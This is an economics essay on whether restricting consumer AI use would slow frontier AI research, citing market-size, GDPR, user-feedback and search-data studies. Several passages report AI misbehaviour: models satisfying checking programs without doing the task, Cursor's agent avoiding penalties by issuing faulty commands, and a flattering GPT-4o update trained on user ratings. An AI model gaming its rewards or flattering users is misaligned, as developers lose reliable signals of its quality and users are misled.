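Larger markets seem to affect some stages of research much more than others. Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* studies three American policies that made vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government set up a fund that protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to pay for flu shots. All three policies were meant to get more people vaccinated with existing products, and none followed a scientific advance, so they are a fairly clean test of how market size affects research.

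Finkelstein compared the six diseases that the policies covered with up to 26 that they did not. Before the policies, companies started about one new clinical trial every two years for each covered disease. Afterwards, they started about 1.2 more per year than the trend in the other diseases would predict. From the seventh year, companies also won approval for more new vaccines.

She found no rise in animal testing or patent filings, even allowing for delays of up to ten years. Her data on these early stages were weaker, so she may have missed a modest effect. But the speed of the response also suggests that companies were finishing old projects. In the first three years, nearly all the new trials came from companies that already had a vaccine on the market, and people in the industry confirmed that firms routinely shelve vaccines that work but would not be profitable.

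If AI companies behave the same way, losing consumers would mostly stop them from turning existing research into products, and would affect the research itself less. The analogy is loose, because universities and other non-profits do part of the scientific groundwork for vaccines, while AI companies pay for much of their own. Finkelstein also estimated that each extra dollar of expected yearly sales led to only 6 cents a year of additional vaccine research. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than their entire revenue in 2025, even excluding the cost of serving customers, so their research could respond to expected sales far more strongly than vaccine research did.

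### Home customers and foreign customers

A company that loses customers at home can still sell abroad. If research depends on the size of the world market, a country that restricts sales to its own consumers shrinks that market only by their share.

Drug research gives some support for this. The United States accounts for about 40 per cent of world drug sales, and companies everywhere develop medicines with American patients in mind. Ho and Pakes (2024), in *Policy Options for the Drug Pricing Conundrum*, argue that high American prices subsidise the drug industry worldwide, and that cutting them would probably reduce research dramatically. If so, American customers pay for research that benefits patients everywhere, including research by companies based elsewhere, and restricting a very large home market would have a much bigger effect than restricting a small one. When Acemoglu and Linn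 added the populations of western Europe and Japan to their measure of market size, the elasticity barely changed. That doesn't settle whether companies follow American or worldwide demand, because the rich countries aged in similar ways.

Home customers seem to have an extra effect on where an industry succeeds. Economists call this the home-market effect. When large-scale production is cheaper, companies tend to set up where demand is greatest and export from there. Costinot, Donaldson and colleagues tested this in *The More We Die, The More We Sell?* with drug sales from around the world. They used the age and sex of each country's population to predict which diseases its people would die of, and so which drugs they would need. Countries exported more of the drugs their own people needed most. They also imported more of these drugs, but the effect on exports was larger, so countries tended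 to be net exporters of the drugs in highest demand at home.

By this logic, a country that kept chatbots from its own public would tend to sell fewer chatbots abroad, and its competitors would sell more. This is a bigger worry for people who define winning as market share than for those who care about the best models. Costinot and colleagues show which drugs a country is likely to sell well, but not whether it will have a strong drug industry. Switzerland has only about nine million people, but it has two of the world's largest drug companies, Roche and Novartis, which sell nearly everything abroad. AI companies should also depend less than drug companies on being near their customers, since a model running in Virginia can answer someone in Jakarta as easily as someone in Ohio.

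### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified crops in Europe are one of the few cases in which governments blocked a technology's market for years but let research continue. The European Union stopped approving new modified crops in late 1998. In June 1999 five governments, led by France and Denmark, announced that they would block further approvals until the Union had rules for labelling and tracing these products. The next approval came in May 2004. Meanwhile, scientists could still develop modified plants in the laboratory and, with a permit, test them in fields.

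A 2003 review by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that applications for field trials of modified crops fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001. About three in five of the companies it surveyed had cancelled research projects on these crops in the previous four years, often blaming unclear law and an uncertain market. In the United States, by contrast, the Department of Agriculture approved almost 1,200 field releases in 2002, then a record.

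Companies then moved research to where their customers were. In 2004 the Swiss company Syngenta decided to transfer its work on modified crops from England to North Carolina. The German chemical company BASF waited more than 13 years for permission to grow Amflora, a potato modified to produce starch for industry, and received it in 2010. In January 2012 BASF stopped developing crops meant only for European farmers and announced that it would move its plant science headquarters from Germany to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians. It kept some research in Ghent and Berlin.

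This looks like strong evidence that a country cannot close a market and keep the lead in research. But the freeze was not the only thing working against European companies:

- European shoppers had turned against modified food by the late 1990s, and supermarkets were removing it from their own brands. Much of the market might have disappeared without the freeze.
- Activists destroyed trial plots in several countries, which made field research riskier and more expensive even though it was legal.
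- American companies such as Monsanto were already ahead, and they had huge maize, soybean and cotton farms to sell to. Some European research would probably have moved there anyway.

The closed market very likely contributed to the decline in field trials, because the trials fell so quickly and the companies' own explanations were so consistent. Nobody can say how much of the decline it caused, because public hostility led to the freeze and also hurt sales directly.

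Europe's freeze was also much harsher than a limit on consumer AI. It kept new modified crops from farmers, who are business customers, so companies had hardly anyone left in Europe to sell them to. An equivalent rule for AI would ban sales to businesses as well as to the public. A limit on consumer AI is more like a rule that lets farmers grow modified crops for industrial starch or animal feed but keeps them out of supermarkets. Under such a rule, BASF might have sold Amflora for years.

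A company based in one country can also keep its main laboratories in another. The German company Bayer became the world's largest seed company when it bought Monsanto in 2018, and it kept the seed business's main research centre in St. Louis. That outcome may satisfy a government that cares about who owns the leading company, but not one that wants the researchers and their knowledge within its borders.

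### Apps and investment after a privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016 and enforced from May 2018, restricted products more mildly. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, app developers had to ask customers' permission before using their data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and had to let them see, correct and erase it. Companies could still sell to the public and do research, but the law made both more expensive for products that depend on personal data.

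Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR drove about a third of the apps out of the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. The drop in new apps is more worrying because, while many of the apps that left may have had few users, nobody knows in advance which new app will become popular. Halving the number of new apps therefore probably meant that Europe missed some successes. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run GDPR reduces people's use of apps by about a third.

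A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) objects that the study has no control group, meaning a comparable set of apps that the law did not affect. It argues that other changes in Google's store may better explain the departures, and that the study probably overstates how many the law caused. This is a serious objection, but it weakens the claim about departures more than the claim about new apps, because a one-off removal of old apps would not explain why fewer people launched new ones.

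A 2018 working paper by Jia, Jin and Wagman looked at investment instead. It compared venture capital deals for young technology companies in Europe with a control group of deals in the United States, before and after the law took effect. European companies had about 18 per cent fewer deals than the American trend would predict, and the average deal raised about 40 per cent less money. The data covered only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce the law. Some of the money may also have gone to American companies instead, which would make the gap larger than Europe's own loss, but the gap is still the relevant measure for anyone worried about national leadership.

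These studies cover small companies selling to the public, which are in a very different position from a laboratory spending billions on a frontier model. Following a rule costs a large company about as much as a small one, so it burdens the small one more. An AI law of this kind would probably harm the start-ups that build apps on frontier models more than the laboratories that make the models. The laboratories would be affected later, through lower sales to those start-ups.

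### One model for many markets

Drug companies make a separate product for each disease, so if the number of patients with one disease falls, they can stop researching it and continue with the others. An AI company trains one general model for all its customers. If it can no longer sell the model to the public, it still needs the model for its business customers, and losing a fifth of its customers doesn't cut the cost of training by a fifth. This is a reason to expect that losing part of the market would slow AI research less than drug research, at least while the remaining customers can pay for the model.

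Without consumers to serve, companies would probably shift research spending from things like voice, personality and entertainment to coding and office work. Acemoglu and Linn's large estimates suggest that companies readily make this kind of switch. This shift might even help frontier progress, if programming skill is more useful for AI research than conversational skill.

AI companies also have less time to earn their money back. A drug can earn good profits for much of its 20-year patent, but a frontier model has only the few months that Ball describes, so losing customers could discourage AI research more. But the few frontier companies are racing one another, and some would keep spending after a fall in sales for fear of falling behind. A drug company can more easily drop a project because its market has hundreds of other possible products.

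Timing could also matter a great deal. In Acemoglu and Linn's simplest model, a company gains nothing by doing research long before its market grows, because a competitor will improve on its product before the customers arrive. AI investors are funding research long before the larger market they expect, which is another reason a permanent limit would worry them far more than a short delay.

The drug estimates can give a rough idea of what a permanent limit would do to a national lead. This calculation assumes that a ban on consumer sales reduces American developers' expected market by 20 per cent, that their progress slows by the same percentage as the number of new drugs would after such a loss, and that foreign rivals' progress does not change. If the elasticity is 0.25, the United States loses a little over half a month of its lead each year, and a lead of six to nine months lasts about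 a decade or more. If the elasticity is 1, it loses about two and a half months a year, and the lead is gone in two and a half to four years. If American developers as a group depended on consumers as heavily as OpenAI does, they would lose half of their market, and the lead would shrink by about two months a year at the lower elasticity and six months a year at the higher one.

Adding these figures to the earlier estimate that OpenAI would lose about 11 per cent of its research money would double-count the lost cash, because a drug company's response to a smaller market already includes the effect of having less cash. The figures are also probably too high for AI, because most of the drug studies measured how companies moved research between diseases, and a general model leaves much less room for that. The number of new drugs is also a poor stand-in for the capability of the best model,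 because a drug company that cancels its tenth-best project has one fewer product to sell, but its best drug is as good as before.

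## What AI developers learn from users' conversations

Consumers give AI companies data as well as money. When someone asks ChatGPT to rewrite a letter, rejects the first draft and keeps the third, OpenAI gets a little evidence of what makes a good letter. If developers need such records to improve their best models, a country that keeps the public from using chatbots will slow its own research even if investors replace all the lost revenue.

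The published experiments suggest a smaller loss from limiting deployment. Training on users' conversations makes models better at following instructions and giving answers people like. There is little sign that it makes them much better at mathematics or science, and developers have other ways to teach those. Programming is a partial exception, because programmers leave unusually clear records of whether a model's work was good.

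### From a chat to a training example

A developer first needs permission to use conversations, which it normally gets through its terms of service and a privacy setting. It then removes personal details and discards most of the conversations because they would teach a model nothing. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) reports that WildFeedback, a research collection of real chats, kept only about 3 per cent of the conversations it drew on. Its makers looked for users who complained, corrected the model or asked for a revision. Even so, about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations they kept had no follow-up message to learn from.

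A complaint may also reflect one person's taste rather than a mistake, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model sort real complaints by whether they would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it classified just under half as applying to everyone.

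Developers have to work out what users' reactions mean. Some reactions are deliberate, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined the feedback tools of 32 AI products and found that many were hard to find or confusingly worded. A thumbs-down also doesn't explain what was wrong. Other reactions are by-products of use, such as editing an answer, rephrasing the question or giving up. Rephrasing usually means the answer missed the point, but people stop replying both when they are satisfied and when they are frustrated.

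Developers usually train on these reactions by building a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to make the main model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-4, using ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue and comparisons that OpenAI had people label. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on the company's own factuality tests. Outsiders can't tell how much of this gain came from user feedback, because GPT-4 was already a more capable model before this training.

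Finally, the developer tests the new model on standard benchmarks, then often gives it to a small share of users to see whether they prefer it to the old one.

### Which conversations companies may use

The large American developers draw much the same line between personal and business accounts.

| Company | Personal accounts, by default | Business accounts, by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on chats unless the user opts out | Does not train on customers' data |
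| Anthropic | May train on chats and coding sessions unless the user opts out | Does not train on customers' data |
| Google | May train on Gemini chats unless the user turns off saved activity | Does not train on office accounts or paid developer use, but may train on free developer use |
| Meta | May train on chats with its assistant, though Europeans can object | Promised in 2025 not to train on what developers send through its interface |

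Anthropic adopted this practice late. Until August 2025, it trained on personal chats only if users opted in. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to choose, and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who allowed training. The company presented this as a choice, but Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, points out that the new terms allow training unless the user turns it off. Users who later opt out can stop future use of their chats but can't remove them from models already trained, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*.

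The new terms did not apply to business, government and education customers, or to developers who use Claude through the API. OpenAI protects its business customers similarly, according to *Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025). Companies do not want a supplier learning from their contracts and source code, and Anthropic is now giving them more control over their data. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system, designed with more than 100 customers, that checks for misuse while keeping the data in storage the customer controls. By late November, business customers could keep their prompts and the model's replies on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

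Consumers matter more to a developer as a source of data than as a source of income. Subscriptions bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, but subscribers and free users supply nearly all the conversations it is allowed to train on by default. Many of these consumers are working programmers, because Anthropic's consumer terms cover anyone who uses Claude Code from a personal account.

### Did Anthropic train Claude on users' chats?

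Anthropic has also said that Claude was not trained on users' conversations. In September 2026 it announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had discussed unpublished findings with Claude. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company's answer that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts".

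If this claim refers to every Claude model, it seems to conflict with the company's own documents. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists users' chats as a source of training data when users allow it. The system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety and testing report that Anthropic published with that model in May 2025, also listed data from users who had opted in. Anthropic describes the training data for its newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models as a mix that includes "public and private datasets", which may or may not cover users' chats.

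The statement could still be true in a narrower sense. The terms allow Anthropic to train on chats but don't require it to, so it may have left them out of the model that searched for enzymes. Or Anthropic may have meant only the chats of Mestre's team. Mestre told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that Claude could reach parts of his team's Google Drive and Slack messages, according to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026). Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company does not train on raw content from such connections unless a user copies it into the chat. Mestre admits he can't tell whether his work influenced the result, and wants companies to separate what a model reads while working from what they train it on.

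A one-line denial in a dispute over scientific credit is poor evidence that Anthropic built one of its best models without any users' chats. If it did, the case for limiting consumer deployment would be much stronger, because a leading developer would have shown that it can do without those chats.

### Gains from real conversations

Academic experiments are small but much more open. Kleine Buening and colleagues found a way to train on conversations without a reward model. Their method relies on the fact that a model can often see what was wrong with its answer once it has read the user's reply. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The method shows the complaint to the same model and calculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its original answer had it known about the complaint in advance. The training signal for each word is

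log (probability with the complaint ÷ probability without it).

If a user's complaint cuts the probability of a word in the model's answer from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, the signal is the natural log of 0.1, about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely. If the user changes the subject, the probabilities hardly move, so the model learns almost nothing from the message.

The team trained four small models on the 14,000 WildFeedback conversations that had a follow-up. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and for a second version trained on 14,000 randomly chosen chats.

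| Test (scores in per cent) | Before | After filtered chats | After random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, how often a judge prefers its answers | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, following exact instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| ArenaHard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

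The biggest gains were in creative writing and in how much a judge liked the answers. Knowledge scores rose by less than a point with filtered chats and not at all with random ones. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. These results may understate what OpenAI could achieve with a stronger model and far more chats, since the method works best when the model understands users' complaints well. The conversations were also with older OpenAI models, so the trained models were learning from other models' mistakes.

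Training Qwen3-4B simply to copy the answers in the collected chats halved its AlpacaEval score, from 37.9 to 18.9. The useful information was in how users reacted, and logged answers from an older model have very little training value.

Researchers can also collect such conversations without running a commercial chatbot. WildFeedback comes from WildChat, about a million conversations that academics collected by giving people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their chats. A country that banned consumer chatbots could still allow services like this for research.

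### What users know that models don't

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether users can tell a model something it couldn't work out alone. They took strong answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and had a model add errors, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial step. They then asked that model and another one to improve the answers, with and without a simulated user's explanation of how to fix the error. They repeated the test on 1,000 real conversations.

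| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

The stronger model gained fewer points from feedback, but feedback removed a larger share of the errors it would otherwise have left in, about two-thirds against about three-fifths for the weaker model. In real conversations the difference was larger, at 63 per cent for the stronger model and 36 per cent for the weaker one. The smaller gain in points may therefore not mean that users matter less as models improve. A better model makes fewer mistakes for users to point out, but it may be unable to find the remaining ones alone.

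The results on real conversations are less reliable. The test counted a revision as successful if it addressed the user's complaint, which is much easier for a model that has read the complaint. Human checkers also agreed only weakly with the automatic scores on these conversations, though they agreed well on the planted errors. The main experiment also used very good feedback, and Gemini 3 Flash's gain shrank from about 9 points to about 3 when the simulated user said only that something was wrong.

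Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found a problem with how developers judge feedback. They took the cases where only the revision that used feedback fixed the error, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. When the revisions were Gemini 3 Flash's and the conversations were real, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the corrected revision only 34 per cent of the time. It seems to have favoured polished style over the correction. This could explain why Liu, Zhang and Choi, who scored revisions with an automatic judge in 2025, found users' feedback unhelpful.

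Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that user feedback carries information the model lacks, so developers couldn't get it by having models train themselves or each other. They did not train a model on the feedback, so this remains a guess. Even if they are right that models need correction from people, the developer's own engineers could provide some of it, for example by pointing out a missing step.

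### Pleasing users and knowing more

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, learns from users unusually quickly. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. In September 2025, Cursor described its method using an example in which the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for making none. A suggestion with probability p of being accepted then earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore earns the most reward by making only suggestions with at least a 25 per cent chance of being accepted.

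Tab, Cursor's code-completion model, handled more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor released new versions several times a day and collected enough user reactions for the next round of training in one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. This improved the product, but it isn't much evidence that the model got better at programming.

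*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, tested whether models that please users more also know more. The team trained a small model on mixtures with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Raising that share from zero to 70 per cent lifted the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of questions from the Arena, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, fell slightly. A short round of extra training rarely adds much knowledge whatever the data, so the lack of improvement on MMLU is less surprising than it looks. Still, the result shows that users' preferences can be a misleading measure of frontier progress.

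### The flattering GPT-4o

Users' ratings can also make a model worse. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it praise users' ideas and agree with them far too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Frik and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that one cause was a new reward signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

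OpenAI's checks before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. User feedback had been part of the training reward and much of the test, so the test was likely to miss this mistake.

Users who give feedback may not be typical. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of 526 ChatGPT users about giving feedback, more than three-quarters were between 18 and 34, although the survey recruited people online and may have missed older users. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their own method can't tell helpful corrections from attempts to push a model into bad behaviour. Developers therefore need people other than the public to decide what a model should learn from its users.

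### Tasks that a computer can check

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had no mass consumer product at the time, showed that a developer could make a model much better at mathematics without users' judgement. It took a pretrained model and trained it on problems whose answers a computer could check. Programs compared its final answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones and ran its code against tests. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for using the required format, and nobody rated its reasoning. During this training, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 per cent to 71 per cent on problems from a difficult American mathematics competition.

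R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand worked examples, more training on checkable problems, and a last stage that included general questions. It used preference-trained reward models only for those general questions, to make answers helpful and harmless. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the competition problems, about the same as o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model of the previous year.

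Users' data may still be useful despite DeepSeek's result. DeepSeek's base model learned from text that included many web pages written by OpenAI's models, as the company later acknowledged, and OpenAI had trained those models partly on users' feedback. DeepSeek's method also needs tasks with answers that a program can verify. It works for a proof or a piece of software, but not for a diplomatic letter or advice on a divorce, where users' reactions are most useful.

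### Paying for what users give away

Developers were already paying people to judge models' answers before ChatGPT existed. To build InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors in 2021 and 2022 to write good answers and rank the model's attempts. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But most of the questions used came from customers of OpenAI's programming interface. A developer with no consumers could easily hire people to judge answers but would have to look harder for realistic questions, though business customers and staff ask plenty.

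Developers now hire specialists to help train models for skilled work. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models and write prompts. A hundred of them working full time would cost about $30 million a year. A banker's corrections are likely to be more useful than those of a ChatGPT user who doesn't know whether the spreadsheet is right.

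Simulated environments replace the user altogether. In a copy of an online shop or a company's software, for example, a model attempts a task and a program checks the result. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. That would pay for about nine days of the company's compute in the third quarter of 2026. But models can satisfy the checking program without doing the task, and a simulated shop has no customers who change their minds halfway through an order.

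Developers can also learn from their own employees' conversations. In December 2025 Anthropic published a study of its employees' work that drew on 200,000 of their Claude Code sessions, about 14 times the number of conversations in Kleine Buening's experiment. The study was about productivity, not model training, but it shows how many records one company's staff produce. Employees are good stand-ins for the engineers and researchers whose work a developer most wants a frontier model to do, though they poorly represent teenagers and people who speak languages the staff don't.

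### Agents and long tasks

Usage data may become more valuable as people give models tasks that take hours. Whether a programmer keeps a model's code is a clearer sign of quality than whether a user likes a chat answer. Real projects are also messier than the tasks contractors invent, and a user who spends an afternoon correcting an agent provides much more information than one who clicks thumbs-down.

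Cursor began training Composer, its agent for multi-step programming tasks, on users' reactions, and in March 2026 reported that it could release an improved version about every five hours. Users kept about 2 per cent more of its edits and sent about 3 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, but they could add up if Cursor can repeat them often. The agent also learned to avoid penalties by issuing faulty commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding cases that contained such commands.

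Long tasks are harder to learn from. If an agent takes 300 steps and the user deletes the result, the deletion doesn't show which step went wrong. Many of the most instructive sessions also take place inside companies, whose contracts keep developers from training on those sessions.

The effect of consumer restrictions on coding-agent data would depend on the restriction. An age limit or a ban on AI companions would remove hardly any of it, because few people under 18 use coding agents heavily. A ban on all personal accounts would cut off the independent programmers whose sessions Anthropic is allowed to use by default, and they would be harder to replace than people who ask everyday questions. But AI companies can buy permission to train on data from the remaining users. OpenAI has offered software developers free daily use of its models in return for the right to train on what they send.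 A company that had lost its consumers could offer business customers a similar discount.

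## Data network effects and diminishing returns

Training on users' conversations seems to bring only modest gains, but these could compound if the improved model attracts more users, who supply more data, until no competitor can catch up. *Contested Ground* (2025) cites this data network effect as one reason the internet companies of the 2000s became so hard to dislodge, even by competitors with better products. If frontier AI worked the same way, a country that kept its public from using chatbots would fall further behind every year.

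Data network effects are probably much weaker for language models. A developer learns less from each additional conversation, and companies with few users have quickly caught up with companies that had many. The main exception is unusual requests, where even a very large developer may have too few examples.

### When a lead in data lasts

In the best-known theory, Hagiu and Wright's *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023) distinguishes across-user learning from within-user learning. Google Maps learns across users, because data from each driver's phone improves the traffic forecast for everyone else. A smart thermostat's learning is within-user, because it learns how warm one household likes its rooms.

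Chatbots can learn both within and across users. Remembering someone's job and writing style is within-user learning, which makes that person less likely to leave but does not improve the next model's abilities. Only across-user learning could speed up frontier progress.

In the theory, an established company with plenty of customer data competes with a newcomer. Each product has some value of its own, plus the value its maker has added by learning from past customers. In each period the companies set prices and all the customers choose the better offer. Both companies may sell at a loss, because winning customers now means having more data later. The newcomer wins if

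its product's own advantage ≥ L(established company) − L(newcomer),

where L is the average value that learning would add to a company's product, now and in all later periods, if it won every customer from now on. Later periods count for less in this average.

Suppose that user data can add at most 10 points of value to a product, at one point per period. The established company has already gained all 10 and the newcomer has no data. If each period counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, the newcomer's data is worth about 5.9 points on average over all future periods, so the newcomer wins if its product is better by about 4.1 points apart from the data. If each period counts for 99 per cent as much, it needs to be better by only about half a point. A newcomer with patient investors can therefore make up for a large gap in data by subsidising its first customers.

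The gap is harder to close when products are free. If prices are stuck at zero, people compare the two products as they are today, so the newcomer needs an advantage of the full 10 points. Most chatbot users pay nothing, so this case is realistic for much of the consumer market, although a developer can still attract people by giving away a better model than its competitors.

Data also differ from ordinary network effects because a telephone network loses value as soon as people leave it, while in Hagiu (2024), *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, the value of learning across users depends on past users as well as current ones. Suppose a developer has collected conversations at a steady rate for four years when a new law removes half its users. A year later it has four and a half years' worth of data instead of five, or 10 per cent less. The loss of useful data would be larger, because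 some old conversations record the mistakes of older models and have lost their value, but it would reach 50 per cent only if all of them had.

Hagiu adds that a company can overcome a competitor's advantage in data more easily than an advantage in users, because the company can buy data or start from public datasets and open models. In *Data-enabled learning* (2021), the economists Hagiu and Wright judge that data network effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in.

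### What half the data is worth

The cost of losing users depends on how quickly the value of extra data falls. A simple formula in which quality rises more and more slowly is

quality = 100 − 100 ÷ √n,

where n is the number of conversations in thousands. Random errors shrink in this way, so it takes four times as many examples to halve them. The table compares this formula with a logarithmic curve, on which every doubling of the data adds the same amount to quality, here 2 points.

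| Conversations before losing half | Quality lost, square-root formula | Quality lost, logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 8.3 points | 2 points |
| 2.5 million | 0.8 points | 2 points |
| 250 million | 0.08 points | 2 points |

Under the square-root formula, losing half the data is serious for a start-up but hardly noticeable for a large developer. On the logarithmic curve, the loss is the same at every scale, and it matters more for a national lead. A developer with ten times as much data as its closest rival leads by 6.6 points on that curve, or by 4.6 points if it loses half its data.

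Hagiu and Wright also consider an S-shaped curve, on which data add nothing until a company has some minimum amount, then help a lot, then stop helping. In that case, a limit on deployment does the most harm if it keeps a company below the minimum. Restricting a new kind of product could therefore reduce learning much more than restricting a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people have already used.

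### Search engines and sales forecasts

Economists have measured these curves mostly for search engines, which record the results people click and use those records to rank results for the next person.

Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, studied policy-driven changes in how long search engines kept their logs. According to CDT's *Yahoo! Data Retention*, Yahoo at one time kept searches in identifiable form for 90 days, while Google and Microsoft kept them for between six and eighteen months. Chiou and Tucker found little evidence that shorter retention made later searches less accurate. This result is reassuring, but the test was not very strong, because the rules covered details that could identify a user, such as IP addresses. A search engine could delete those and still keep anonymous counts of which results people had clicked.

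*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020 Cliqz answered the same 5,000 queries repeatedly with the same algorithm, varying how much of its past search records it used, from 0.1 per cent to all of them. Raters who did not know which search engine had produced the results then scored them for about 500 of the queries.

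For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20 per cent of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, its results were much worse and were still improving when it used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones. Rare queries, each typed about once a week, made up 74 per cent of all searches.

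Schaefer and Sapi (2023), as described by Klein and colleagues, found a similar pattern in Yahoo's records. People clicked the top result more often when the search engine had seen the query more often. Increasing the number of past searches for a query from one to 5,000 raised the click rate by 3 to 5 percentage points. Yahoo also learned faster when it could follow individual users, which suggests that learning within one user and across users can reinforce each other.

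Bajari and colleagues (2019) studied Amazon's forecasts of product sales. The forecasts improved as Amazon collected a longer sales history for a product, but by less and less. Adding more products to the same category barely helped. A company can therefore gain a lot of data without learning much if the new data are about something else.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful estimate for judging the effect of losing users. For a year, the researchers followed about 44,000 queries that were new to Microsoft's Bing and measured how much the results improved as searches accumulated. Quality rose almost exactly with the logarithm of the number of searches. They estimate that if Bing had Google's data, people would click its top result 24.8 per cent of the time instead of 23.5 per cent. On the same curve, losing half its searches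 would lower Bing's click rate by roughly half a percentage point. They call this analysis the more speculative part of their work because it relies on strong assumptions and on new queries only.

Allcott and colleagues also estimated how market shares would change if Google had to share its data. Google's share of American desktop searches would stay at 88.9 per cent. Bing would improve only a little, and users would hardly notice. The researchers also made Bing visibly worse for some participants by reversing the order of its results. Bing's share among these people fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The data feedback loop depends on better quality attracting more users, and in search this link also looks weak.

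Klein and colleagues are more optimistic about sharing data, and they support a European rule that requires Google to share its data. Their results don't really conflict with Allcott's, because Cliqz was tiny and would have benefited a great deal from extra data about rare queries, whereas Bing already had enough data for most purposes. A large American AI developer that lost some of its users would be much more like Bing than Cliqz.

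### Language models since ChatGPT

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, called network effects "relatively minor" for AI companies compared with economies of scale in production. They accepted that conversations with a chatbot can improve it. But training a model costs the same however many people use it (more than $100 million for GPT-4), while answering one more question costs very little. The company with the most sales can spread the cost of training over more customers, so users matter mainly for the revenue they bring in.

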